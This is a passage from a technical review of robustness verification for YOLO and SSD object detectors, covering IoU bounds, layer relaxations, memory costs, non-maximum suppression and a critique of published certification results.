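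Liu and colleagues also describe boxes by centre and size, which preserves the coupling, but they use Gurobi, a general optimisation program, to search for the lowest IoU. They formulate the search as a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which allows products of unknowns and yes-or-no choices. This is slower than checking IoUCert's list of 169 boxes, but it can also handle the overlap between two predicted boxes, which they need for NMS. IoUCert's list assumes that one of the two boxes is fixed.

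### The overlap test as extra network layers

Elboher and colleagues take a different route and append the overlap test to the network as additional layers. The layers compute the shared area I and the combined area U. Most verifiers don't support division by an unknown quantity, so a final layer computes

z = I − τ · U

instead of I / U, where τ is the IoU threshold. As U is positive, z is positive exactly when the IoU exceeds τ. An existing verifier can then treat "z stays above zero" like any other property of a network output.

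Elboher and colleagues call this an equivalent linear constraint. It is linear in I and U, but both areas involve multiplying an uncertain width by an uncertain height, so the encoding removes the division but still contains products. It would not help plain interval bounds in the example, where the lower bound on z at τ = 0.7 is 0.1024 − 0.7 × 0.288 = −0.10. Brückner and colleagues criticise the method for loose bounds on maximum, minimum and division. The criticism about division does not apply, since the encoding avoids it, but the maxima, minima and products do need relaxations.

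Extra layers let a verifier trace linear bounds from z back to the image. It could then use relationships between the edges that are lost when each edge has its own range. Whether this outweighs the loose bound on the product depends on the network, and the published comparison doesn't settle it.

Elboher and colleagues compared their method, which encodes IoU as layers, with IBP IoU on handwritten digits and runways, and report that it solved about 70% more cases than the best rival setting. On the digits, it reached a verdict in 423 cases, against 240 for IBP IoU. But 240 of its 423 verdicts were "unsafe", which IBP IoU never returned in these tests. IBP IoU proved more cases safe, with 240 against 183 on digits and 263 against 135 on runways, although the runway totals differ slightly (720 cases for IBP IoU, 680 for the layer encoding). IBP IoU was also faster, taking about a hundredth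 of a second per case, while the layer encoding took 2.7 seconds on digits and 1.6 on runways. The comparison leaves out the version of IBP IoU with full CROWN bounds, which Cohen and colleagues had found to be the strongest. The layer encoding's larger number of verdicts thus reflects its search for counterexamples, and is little evidence in favour of encoding IoU as layers.

### Tighter bounds, similar run times

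Brückner and colleagues compared coupled constraints with independent edges inside the same verifier, which supplied the network bounds for both methods. They recorded IoU bounds for all the boxes of their SSD under brightness changes of up to 0.02. Coupling shortened the IoU interval by 51% to 65% on average, depending on its original length. In the example, coupling shortens the interval by a similar 47%, from 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

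The time for a complete verification hardly changed. These are four of their settings, with the number of branches added up over 50 images and the mean time per image:

| Model and perturbation | Branches, independent edges | Branches, coupled | Seconds, independent edges | Seconds, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, contrast 0.02 | 84 | 72 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| SSD, brightness 0.02 | 378 | 370 | 114.5 | 114.1 |
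| SSD, brightness 0.05 | 1,236 | 1,192 | 389.6 | 404.5 |
| YOLOv2, brightness 0.3 | 1,102 | 1,096 | 38.2 | 39.4 |

The contrast setting in the top row had the largest saving, with 14% fewer branches and 5% less time. On YOLOv2, coupling made most runs very slightly slower.

To explain this, Brückner and colleagues give a simple cost formula. Let n be the number of branches with the looser bounds and s the number that tighter bounds avoid. Each branch costs c_prop for bound propagation through the network, plus c_base for the looser IoU bounds or c_opt for the tighter ones. The total times are then roughly

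t_base = n · (c_base + c_prop)

t_opt = (n − s) · (c_opt + c_prop)

and the time saved is

t_base − t_opt = s · (c_opt + c_prop) − n · (c_opt − c_base)

Tighter bounds save the full time of s branches but add a little time to all n. In the second row of the table, these two effects nearly balance. Branches take 15.1 seconds on average with independent edges and 15.4 with coupled constraints. Avoiding 8 branches saves about 123 seconds over the 50 images, while the extra 0.28 seconds on each of 378 branches adds about 107. The net saving of 16 seconds is about a third of a second per image, which could easily be timing noise.

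Avoiding even a few branches may save many seconds when propagation is slow, as Brückner and colleagues infer, but it saves only a small share of the total time. If the tighter bounds took no extra time to compute, the formula would reduce to a relative saving of s / n, which is 2% for the second row and 14% at best. A faster implementation of the 169-box search would therefore help little, mainly because the tighter bounds avoid so few branches.

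The example suggests why. Suppose one round of splitting halves the uncertainty, so that the centre lies at 0.5 ± 0.01 and the side between 0.38 and 0.42. Treating the edges as independent now gives a lowest IoU of 0.81, the same value coupling gave before the split, and the proof succeeds. Coupling avoids that one split, but only when the threshold lies between the two bounds. It doesn't help when the verifier splits for another reason, such as uncertainty about which box has the highest score.

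Brückner and colleagues also report that tighter bounds avoided over 95% of branches in some groups of boxes, which seems to contradict the 2% fall in the total number of branches. Both figures are for the SSD at brightness 0.02. The high percentages come only from boxes whose looser IoU interval was longer than 0.5; for shorter intervals, the share was below 1%. An interval longer than 0.5 between 0 and 1 always contains 0.5, so the looser method could never settle such a box at that threshold. But these statistics cover every anchor box, and most anchor boxes cannot become the detector's final output, so settling them sooner probably saves no branches in the complete run.

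The bounds on the network's output can matter far more than the method used to bound IoU. Cohen and colleagues combined their exact IoU method with weaker bounds on the network. On runway images with noise of up to 0.0004, replacing CROWN with CROWN-IBP, which mixes linear and interval bounds and needs less computation, cut the share of certified boxes from 97% to 8%. With plain IBP through the network, they certified no boxes in any of their tests.

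## Layers that loosen the bounds: size, activations, pooling and several heads

Any method for bounding IoU starts from ranges for the raw offsets and scores, and the network's layers determine how wide those ranges are. Convolutions add no error to linear bounds, but nonlinear layers do, and this error grows on the way to the heads.

### How looseness builds up

Only neurons with an undecided sign need a relaxation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that CROWN first computes rough bounds for every neuron with a quick interval pass. CROWN then tightens the bounds on the inputs of each nonlinear layer, because the relaxation depends on them, and bounds the network's output last. Loose bounds in an early layer therefore widen the relaxations of undecided neurons and make other neurons look undecided when their sign is fixed.

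Plain intervals also lose precision in the linear layers. If a neuron computes a weighted sum, the width of its interval is

output width = |w₁| · width₁ + |w₂| · width₂ + …

Because of the absolute values, errors never cancel. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a first layer compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Adding these two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, twice the true width, even though every step is linear.

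Such factors multiply over many layers. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals and measured how far the final bounds moved. They tested handwritten-digit networks with 256 neurons per layer. The shallowest, labelled 256×2, needed no replacement, and its bounds agreed to about seven decimal places. The lower bound was off by up to 5.6 for 256×4 and by up to 792 for 256×6. All the bounds remained sound, but an error of 792 makes a bound useless.

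Branch and bound can remove this error, but the search takes memory as well as time, because the verifier stores the subproblems it has not yet settled. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on some handwritten-digit classifiers, which are far smaller than detectors, before reaching its limit of 120 seconds per property. More memory or other settings might have let it finish.

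### Why large images need so much memory

Liu and colleagues estimate 5,000 GB for a full-size YOLO, about ten times the main memory of their server, and conclude that formal verification is infeasible at this scale. They give no derivation, so what the figure could refer to needs checking.

It can't refer to interval bound propagation (IBP). At 640 pixels, YOLOv3 has about 90 million neurons whose activation function bends at zero. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each, at four bytes per bound, takes 0.7 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card.

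Linear bounds need much more, because each one has a coefficient for every input it depends on. In the first layer of YOLOv3, 32 filters slide over the whole image, which gives 13.1 million neurons. The memory for their coefficients depends on how the verifier stores them:

| Storage of the first layer's coefficients | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, every neuron against every pixel value | 16 trillion | 64,000 GB |
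| One window of 27 pixel values per neuron | 354 million | 1.4 GB |
| The 32 filters, stored once | 864 | 3.5 kilobytes |

The full matrix grows with the fourth power of the image's side length, since the numbers of rows and columns both grow with the number of pixels. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that writes convolutions out this way. It works well for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where the matrix in the table would take 0.4 GB. At 640 by 640 pixels, the side is 20 times as long, so the matrix is 160,000 times as large.

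Better storage avoids most of this, but the savings shrink as the bounds pass through more layers, as *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so the verifier can store a single copy. The relaxation of a ReLU layer then multiplies each neuron's coefficients by a different slope, and from there on the verifier has to store a separate window of coefficients for every position. The windows also widen. After two convolutions of width 3, a neuron depends on 5 inputs along each axis, and deep in a detector it can depend on most of the image.

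The 5,000 GB may come from the last step of linear bound propagation, which expresses every output of the network in terms of every pixel value. The anchor-free models that Liu and colleagues tested have about 1.2 million outputs (8,400 × 144). With 1,228,800 pixel values and four bytes per coefficient, one bound for each output takes 5,900 GB. The 2.1 million outputs of an anchor-based YOLOv3 would take 10,500 GB. This explanation is a guess, but the calculated figure is of the right order of magnitude.

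If the guess is right, the figure overstates the memory a verifier needs, because it does not have to handle all the outputs at once. The coefficients of one output take 5 megabytes at the pixels and 52 megabytes at the first layer, so a 24 GB card, the largest that Ladner and colleagues list for the competition, could process a few hundred outputs at a time.

Time then becomes the obstacle. CROWN makes a separate backward pass for each neuron whose input it tightens, and according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), such a pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. Redmon and Farhadi reported that YOLOv3 takes 51 milliseconds to run once. At that speed, 90 million passes would take more than 50 days for one photograph, not counting any branching. This estimate is crude, because newer hardware is much faster and passes from the early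 layers are short.

Recent software can analyze larger networks. Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. None of the earlier DeepPoly programs they tested could finish it, and the largest network any of them completed had 968,000 neurons. YOLOv3 at 640 pixels still has six to seven times as many neurons as VGG-16, and completing the analysis doesn't mean the bounds are tight enough to prove anything.

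Memory use also depends on which changes to the image are permitted. Liu and colleagues let every pixel vary independently. For a brightness change, a verifier can work forwards through the network and bound each neuron by two straight lines in the single parameter t. This takes four numbers per neuron, or 1.4 GB for all of YOLOv3. Brückner and colleagues note that forward propagation misses some dependencies between neurons, so these bounds would be looser than CROWN's. For changes with one parameter, loose bounds will therefore probably prevent a proof on a full-size YOLO before memory limits do.

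### Relaxing LeakyReLU

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope c:

f(x) = max(c·x, x)

Suppose the input lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. As with ReLU, the upper line joins the end points of the curve, (l, c·l) and (u, u). For the lower line, the verifier can use y = a·x with any slope a from c to 1. A slope above 1 would put the line above the curve for positive inputs, and a slope below c would do so for negative inputs.

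The area between the two lines is a measure of how much the relaxation gives away. It has three parts:

above the curve: ½ · (1 − c) · |l| · u

below the curve, left of zero: ½ · l² · (a − c)

below the curve, right of zero: ½ · u² · (1 − a)

Raising a enlarges the left part and shrinks the right part. The total changes at a constant rate, ½ · (l² − u²), so the best slope is always at one end of its range. The best slope is 1 if u is larger than |l|, and c if u is smaller.

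Brückner and colleagues work through the case c = 0.1, l = −2 and u = 5. The area above the curve is 4.5 for any lower line. Earlier work on LeakyReLU always set a = c, which gives an area of 11.25 below the curve and 15.75 in total. Setting a = 1 reduces the area below the curve to 1.8 and the total by 60%, to 6.3.

For a plain ReLU with the same inputs, the two totals would be 17.5 and 7, so LeakyReLU is slightly easier to enclose. Its drawback is that a neuron with a negative input still passes on a tenth of the variation, whereas a ReLU neuron would output zero and drop out of the calculation.

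The smallest area does not always give the best final bound. If the detection depends on f(x) + 0.5 staying positive, the slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, while the slope of 0.1 gives −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which proves the property. For f(x) − 0.5x + 1.5, the slope of 1 is better, with a lower bound of 0.5 compared with −0.5 for the slope of 0.1. Because the right choice depends on what later layers do with the neuron, Brückner and colleagues also let their verifier adjust the slopes by gradient descent, a technique that α-CROWN introduced for ReLU.

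### Max pooling and average pooling

Pooling layers shrink the feature grid by merging small windows of values, typically 2 by 2. Average pooling (AvgPool) outputs the mean of each window, which is a linear function, so linear bounds pass through it exactly. Max pooling (MaxPool) outputs the largest value in each window, and the position of that value can change from one permitted image to another.

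If a pooling window holds two values, t and −t, with t between −1 and 1, their average is always 0, and a linear verifier computes it exactly. Their maximum is |t|, which bends at zero. The best upper line is the constant 1 and a valid lower line is the constant 0, so at t = 0 the verifier's bounds are 0 and 1, although the true value is 0. To remove this error, the verifier has to split the problem by which value is larger. In a window of four values, any of the four can be the largest. YOLOv3-tiny has about 34,000 such windows for a 64-pixel image, in addition to about 140,000 LeakyReLU neurons.

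Brückner and colleagues replaced MaxPool with AvgPool in their SSD and YOLOv3 models, and they measured the effect by training a YOLOv3-tiny of each kind on runway images of 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy hardly differed. The mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 86.88% with MaxPool and 86.59% with AvgPool, and the average over stricter thresholds was 41.67% against 40.90%. Verification differed enormously. The table shows the results for brightness changes on 50 images per model, as images proved robust, timed out and proved not robust, with the mean time per image:

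| Brightness ε | AvgPool | Seconds | MaxPool | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 3 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 20 | 41 / 9 / 0 | 970 |
| 0.3 | 50 / 0 / 0 | 56 | 15 / 33 / 2 | 1,602 |
| 0.5 | 47 / 0 / 3 | 90 | 0 / 45 / 5 | 1,620 |
| 1.0 | 28 / 0 / 22 | 104 | 0 / 27 / 23 | 975 |

The verifier timed out after 1,800 seconds on an image, so the MaxPool times understate the real gap. Motion blur was less of a problem. At ε = 0.3 and a blur angle of 0°, the verifier verified all 50 images for both models, in 17 seconds with AvgPool and 347 seconds with MaxPool.

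As with any altered network, a proof for the AvgPool model doesn't cover the original, because the two networks have different layers and separately trained weights. Similar average accuracy doesn't imply similar behaviour on any one image. For brightness at ε = 1.0, the failure counts are close, at 23 and 22. For motion blur at 45°, the verifier found 10 failures in the MaxPool model and 3 in the AvgPool model, even though 19 of the MaxPool runs timed out. This difference could be chance, since the test used 50 images and one trained network of each kind, but it gives no reason to assume that the proofs carry over.

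The objection disappears if engineers deploy the AvgPool model itself. On this task, they would lose 0.3 percentage points of mAP in exchange for a detector they can verify, which seems worthwhile. A test on runways can't establish whether the loss would stay this small on harder tasks with many classes.

MaxPool is also partly a problem specific to YOLOv3-tiny. The standard YOLOv3 shrinks its grids with stride-2 convolutions, which are linear, so researchers who choose YOLOv3-tiny for its size take on a layer that the full network doesn't have.

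### Several heads, skip connections and attention

The YOLOv3-tiny models have two heads, one for grid cells of 16 pixels and one for cells of 32. The finer head takes features from an earlier layer together with enlarged features from a deeper one. Enlarging and joining only copy values, so they need no relaxation, but a verifier must follow both paths back to the image and add up their coefficients where the paths meet. Brückner and colleagues say that most earlier work on verifying detectors didn't consider heads at several scales. The second head mainly adds more boxes, each of which may be a candidate for the highest score.

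Skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, loosen the bounds under some verification methods but not others. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the skipped layers compute −0.5x. The sum is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Linear bounds add the coefficients 1 and −0.5 and get this range exactly. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives −1.5 to 1.5, three times the true width. The backbone of the full YOLOv3 has 23 skip connections, while YOLOv3-tiny has none. Linear methods have long been able to handle them. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) tracks which earlier neurons each neuron depends on, through both convolutions and skip connections, and computes only with those.

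Attention layers, which some newer YOLO versions contain, are harder to bound. An attention layer compares every grid position with every other, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to mix features from all positions. The comparison and the mixing both multiply two uncertain values, and the softmax adds exponentials and a division. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product allow −1 when both are 0, although the true product is 0. Splitting the range of x in half reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5, but as with the products in IoU, further splits never remove it entirely.

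Attention also lacks the local windows that save memory in convolutions. Every output depends on the whole grid, so on a grid of 20 by 20 positions, one set of attention weights has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries.

Verifiers can still handle attention in principle. According to the α,β-CROWN tutorial, a verifier can handle any operation that has an efficiently computable linear relaxation. The program already covers products and quotients, and its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues includes transformers, the networks built around attention. On a network the size of a detector, however, the bounds may be too loose and the search too long.

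### Training that makes verification easier

Engineers can also change the weights without changing the layers. The simplified YOLOv2 network in the verification competition combines both kinds of change. It has a smaller backbone in place of the original large one, and it was trained adversarially with an ℓ1 penalty.

Adversarial training trains the network to answer correctly on images altered to make it fail. This makes more robustness properties true, but it doesn't directly make them easier to prove. The ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of all weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. The same absolute values appear in the formula for interval widths above, so smaller weights give narrower intervals and leave fewer neurons with an undecided sign to split.

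The benefit may not extend far beyond the training conditions. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on the handwritten-digit classifiers trained with methods that use a verifier's bounds. The researchers had trained these classifiers for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and tested them at 0.15.

It is unclear how much the training helped the YOLOv2 network, because its developers changed several things at once. For brightness changes of up to 0.05, Brückner and colleagues needed 308 branches for 50 images on this network and 1,192 on their SSD. Each branch took about 2 seconds on the YOLOv2 network and 17 on the SSD. The smaller backbone explains the faster branches, but the training, the network's size or the different images could explain why there were fewer of them. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same small network without the penalty and the adversarial images, and verify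 it again.

Specially trained weights limit a result much as a replaced layer does. The proofs hold for the competition's network, and we can infer little from them about a YOLOv2 trained only for accuracy. Robust training can also reduce a network's performance. Liu and colleagues argue that demanding full robustness around every image often reduces it substantially, which is one of their reasons for settling for a probabilistic guarantee on unmodified models.

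## Confidence ranking and non-maximum suppression

Once a verifier has bounded the position and score of every predicted box, it must still determine which boxes the detector outputs. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) selects them by comparing scores, but the verifier has only a range for each score.

### How a small change in score changes the output

Liu and colleagues write NMS as three rules about its result, with a confidence threshold ι and an overlap threshold η:

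- every kept box scores at least ι;
- every deleted box that scores at least ι overlaps a kept box of the same class with an IoU of η or more, and the kept box scores at least as high;
- any two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

They set ι to 0.25 and η to 0.45. If no two scores are equal, only one set of boxes satisfies all three rules. The usual procedure finds that set by repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring remaining box and deleting its neighbours.

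The set of output boxes can change abruptly when two scores swap places, even if no box moves. Suppose three boxes of the same class, each 100 by 100 pixels, lie in a row. Box B is 30 pixels to the right of A, and C is 30 pixels to the right of B. Neighbours have an IoU of 7,000 / 13,000 = 0.54, which is enough for deletion, but A and C have an IoU of only 4,000 / 16,000 = 0.25. If B scores highest, it deletes A and C, and the detector outputs one box. If A scores highest, it deletes B, and C survives because only B overlaps it enough to delete it. The detector then outputs two boxes.

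A verifier that follows this procedure step by step must consider every order that the score ranges allow. Ten boxes with overlapping ranges can be ordered in up to 10! = 3,628,800 ways, many of which produce the same output. Overlapping ranges are common because neighbouring boxes on the same object cover almost the same part of the image and so all score highly, as *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains.

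A proof must also match the version of NMS in use. Ultralytics' current code offers a standard and a fast version. Fast NMS, as usually defined, deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring box, even if the higher-scoring box is itself deleted. With the order A, B, C, it would also delete C and output only A. Ultralytics has made NMS optional in YOLO26.

### From 240 boxes to 25,200

At 128 by 128 pixels, the larger YOLOv3-tiny that Brückner and colleagues verified has grids of 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 positions, and therefore (64 + 16) × 3 = 240 boxes, against 25,200 for the full YOLOv3 at 640 by 640. Since NMS may have to compare any box with any other, the number of possible pairs is

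240 × 239 / 2 = 28,680

25,200 × 25,199 / 2 = 317,507,400

The full network has 105 times as many boxes but 11,000 times as many pairs. Most pairs do not affect the result, because a box whose highest possible score is below ι can neither appear in the output nor delete another box. A verifier can discard more of these boxes when its score bounds are tighter. Loose bounds from the network's layers make the position of each box less certain and also leave more boxes to compare.

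Ladner and colleagues define the competition's YOLO property on the raw boxes, so it doesn't cover NMS. NMS could still delete the box that satisfies the property if a misplaced neighbour has a higher score, so a proof doesn't guarantee a correct final output.

### Keeping only the top-scoring box

For images with a single object, Brückner and colleagues replace NMS with a simpler rule, under which the detector outputs its highest-scoring box if the score passes the threshold. The verifier then only needs to determine which boxes could have the highest score.

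In their example, one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, so either could win. To find all such candidates, the verifier takes the highest lower bound, here 0.7, and keeps every box whose upper bound is at least that high. It would discard a third box that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. The verifier then bounds each candidate's IoU with the true box. If every candidate overlaps enough and has the right class, it doesn't matter which one wins. The winning score is also between 0.7 and 0.9 in either case, so the detector isn't penalized for the first box's lower bound of 0.5. If some candidates pass and others fail, the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

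Keeping only the top-scoring box takes one pass over the boxes, whereas NMS compares pairs. Brückner and colleagues say they adopt this rule "without loss of generality" and leave NMS itself to future work. They argue that every post-processing method keeps at least the top-scoring box, so when NMS outputs one box, right or wrong, the simpler rule outputs the same box. A correct result for a single object is one box, so NMS is wrong if it outputs several, and they acknowledge that the simpler rule may then be either wrong or correct. They conclude that the rule is at least as accurate as NMS and does not alter the model's correctness.

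The second half of that conclusion does not follow. In a photograph of one runway, the detector might place a good box on the runway with a score of 0.9 and a false box on a taxiway with a score of 0.6. The boxes don't overlap, so NMS keeps both, and the output fails the requirement of exactly one box. The simpler rule drops the taxiway box, and its output passes. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) lists the failure to suppress false positives among the weaknesses of greedy NMS.

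*Learning non-maximum suppression* calls NMS trivial for images with one object, but the remark is about removing duplicate boxes. With no second object nearby, a designer can safely delete boxes over a wider area. If η is set to zero, NMS deletes every box of a class except the best. For a detector whose only class is runways, this is the same as the simpler rule of keeping only the best box.

Only the "not robust" verdicts therefore certainly carry over to NMS, because if the top-scoring box is wrong, the output of NMS is wrong too. A "robust" verdict may not hold, since NMS can also keep a false second box. The published counts of robust images are thus an upper limit for the same networks with ordinary NMS. Brückner and colleagues don't report how often a second box passes the threshold, so it is unknown how far the true counts fall below that limit. Their SSD keeps boxes with scores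 as low as 0.15, so false boxes could easily be among them.

The proofs do hold for a detector that outputs only one box, as their SSD does. An engineer could deploy it as is, but it would miss one of two parallel runways.

The same tools could probably close most of the gap. The verifier would have to bound the IoU with the true box for every box that might pass the confidence threshold, not only for those that might rank first. If all of these boxes overlap the true box sufficiently, the only false detections still possible are duplicates of the runway. This test is stricter than necessary because it also rejects poor boxes that NMS would have deleted, so it would lose some of the existing proofs.

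### Sampling the outputs and proving the suppression

Liu and colleagues keep NMS but give up formal bounds on the network. They study disappearance, one object at a time. An object counts as detected if at least one output box has the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. Extra false boxes don't count as failures, so this property is weaker than the one for single-object images.

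Their first step estimates the range of the network's outputs. They draw 30,000 random images from the permitted set and record, for each output number j, the largest deviation vⱼ from its value on the original image. They then draw 5,000 new images and look for the smallest factor c that makes all of their outputs fit into the region

Z = { y : |yⱼ − F(x₀)ⱼ| ≤ c · vⱼ for every output j }

where F(x₀) is the network's output on the original image. The second batch has to determine only one number, c, and this keeps the sample small. For d unknown numbers, the theorem that they use requires

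N ≥ 2 ln(1/β) / α + 2d + 2d · ln(2/α) / α

Here α is the share of random images whose outputs may fall outside Z, and β is the probability of having drawn a misleading sample. For d = 1 and α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are 932.4, 2 and 1,072.4, so 2,007 images are enough. Liu and colleagues use 5,000, well over that number. The requirement doesn't apply to the first batch, whose size affects only how closely Z fits the real outputs.

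The second step checks NMS for every output in Z, including combinations of numbers that no sampled image produced. It does not follow the deletions one by one. Instead, it looks for a single box with two properties that hold everywhere in Z:

- the box has the right class, scores at least ι and overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least τ;
- any box that could delete it also overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least τ.

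One such box is enough to prove that the object cannot disappear. If NMS keeps the box, the object is detected. If NMS deletes it, the second NMS rule guarantees that a kept box overlaps it and has a higher score, and this kept box is also good enough. The verifier therefore doesn't need to determine the order of the scores. In the example with ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.8, either box can have the higher score as long as both fit the object.

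The test can fail to verify objects that are in fact safe. One good box might pass the confidence threshold under some perturbations and another under all the rest, so that the detector always finds the object although neither box passes every time.

The mixed-integer program uses bisection to find the lowest IoU that a box can have. For a trial value t, the solver minimises I − t · U over Z, where I is the shared area and U the combined area. If the minimum is not negative, the IoU never falls below t, and the next trial value is higher. About 17 rounds narrow the answer to within 0.00001. Because most boxes can be excluded beforehand, the whole NMS check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

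The published pseudocode checks fewer boxes than the definition requires. It compares each candidate only with boxes whose class is uncertain, even though a badly placed box that certainly has the right class could also suppress the candidate. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but a program that followed the pseudocode literally would wrongly certify some objects.

If no box qualifies, the solver returns a point in Z at which the object disappears. The network may be unable to produce that output, because Z lets all the numbers vary independently. The third step therefore estimates how far the point is from the outputs the network can produce. If the distance is 0.01 or less, the method reports "unsafe". Otherwise it cuts a ball of that radius out of Z.

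The nearest of 2,000 sampled outputs would be a poor estimate of this distance, since random samples in so many dimensions rarely come close to any given point. Liu and colleagues correct for this with the formula

distance = (B − C · (A − B)) / (1 + 2C)

and use zero if the result is negative. A and B are the distances from the point to the farthest and the nearest sample, and C is large when the sampled outputs all lie about equally far from one another. With A = 6, B = 5 and C = 2, the estimate shrinks from 5 to 0.6.

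They allow only one round of refinement, because every round weakens the guarantee. Refinement raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model. The method also reports "unsafe" when the rounds run out, so this verdict can just mean that it found no certificate.

With one round, the steps together give 98% confidence (1 − 2α) that at most 2% of the random images make a certified object disappear. The 37,000 images are the batches of 30,000 and 5,000 plus the 2,000 for the distance. The estimate of C reuses images from the first two batches.

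### Results on eight YOLO models

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large models from the YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 series, all apparently with anchor-free heads. They used 100 COCO photographs containing 527 objects and added uniform random noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255, one or two steps on the usual brightness scale, to every pixel value. They avoided larger values because these made the networks so fragile that all methods found failures quickly. Run times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds, depending on the model.

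To check the certificates, they drew another million random images per object and recorded which objects withstood them. The table covers four of the models at τ = 0.5, with counts of certified objects calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives certified robust accuracy, the share of certified objects that also withstood the million images.

| Model | ε | Withstood a million images | Certified | Of these, not robust | Certified robust accuracy |
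|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yolov3u | 1/255 | 374 | 360 | 2 | 99.4% |
| yolov3u | 2/255 | 365 | 313 | 0 | 100% |
| yolov5xu | 1/255 | 387 | 368 | 1 | 99.7% |
| yolov5xu | 2/255 | 372 | 338 | 1 | 99.7% |
| yolov8m | 1/255 | 376 | 370 | 4 | 98.9% |
| yolov8m | 2/255 | 361 | 343 | 4 | 98.8% |
| yolo11x | 1/255 | 390 | 374 | 4 | 98.9% |
| yolo11x | 2/255 | 379 | 325 | 2 | 99.4% |

Accuracy was between 98.6% and 100% across all eight models. The few exceptions are consistent with the theory, because each certificate has a 2% chance of being wrong, and even a correct one allows some failures among a million images.

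Weak random noise rarely makes an object disappear, which makes the high percentages less impressive. For yolo11x, 137 of the 527 objects failed at 1/255, and only 11 more failed at 2/255. The detector had probably already missed most of the 137 on the original photograph. Simply certifying at 2/255 every object that withstood 1/255 would have been right for about 379 of 390 objects, or 97%.

Smaller tests gave similar results. On 40 pictures from the researchers' own autonomous vehicles, with even weaker noise, every certified object passed the check. The researchers also adapted the NMS step to cover false boxes by requiring every box that might pass the confidence threshold to overlap some true box. No certificate proved wrong in a test on ten photographs with three kinds of noise, but that is too few photographs to estimate the error rate reliably.

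### A cheaper route to the same guarantee

Liu and colleagues calculate that a rival sampling method would need millions of images to bound every predicted box at once. Certifying one object requires far fewer. If the complete detector, including NMS, still finds the object on 194 random images, we can be 98% confident that it fails on fewer than 2% of the permitted images, because 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just below 0.02. If it finds the object on all 37,000 images, the limit falls to about one in 9,500.

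The formal treatment of NMS is therefore unnecessary for the statistical guarantee. It makes the method more conservative, because the method certifies an object only if every combination of outputs in Z is harmless, including combinations that never occurred in the sample. The resulting IoU bound is usually lower than the lowest IoU in a random sample. No theorem in the paper shows how much protection this extra margin gives.

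### Unsound, or a different claim?

Brückner and colleagues write that the method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". This is true of the large YOLO models, but Liu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say they are concerned with realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, not attacks. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) treats the two as separate questions, one about the worst case and the other about how often random changes leave the output unchanged.

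The words "even for small models" seem unfair, because Liu and colleagues replaced sampling with sound bounds for a six-layer runway network and derived a refinement step that is valid for every permitted image.

Even if the claim about large models is correct, a failure rate of 2% is high for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. If the noise is independent from one picture to the next, the detector could lose the object every 1.7 seconds on average. More samples would lower the 2% limit with moderate extra computation. Choosing a realistic noise distribution is harder because it requires knowing the noise of the particular camera, and uniform noise is only a convenient substitute.

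The certificates offer no protection against an attacker, as the paper's own measurements show. Liu and colleagues compared each certified IoU with the lowest IoU reached by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts all the pixel values in whichever direction harms the detection most. At τ = 0.5, the two values differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. They present a smaller difference as a sign of a tighter bound, which would be reasonable if the certified values lay below those of the attack, as a lower bound that holds for every permitted image must.

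The averages show that many of the certified values lie above the PGD results. For YOLOv8x at 2/255, the rival method's bound, which comes from a million random images, differs from the PGD result by 0.61 on average. Random images rarely lower the IoU more than an attack does, so the rival's values must mostly be higher. As no IoU exceeds 1, the PGD results then average about 0.39 or less. The certified values differ from the PGD results by 0.51 on average, so if they were all lower, their average would be negative. A chart from a further experiment also supports this. Its labels give the certified IoU minus the PGD result, and all are positive, though smaller, at 0.07 to 0.16.

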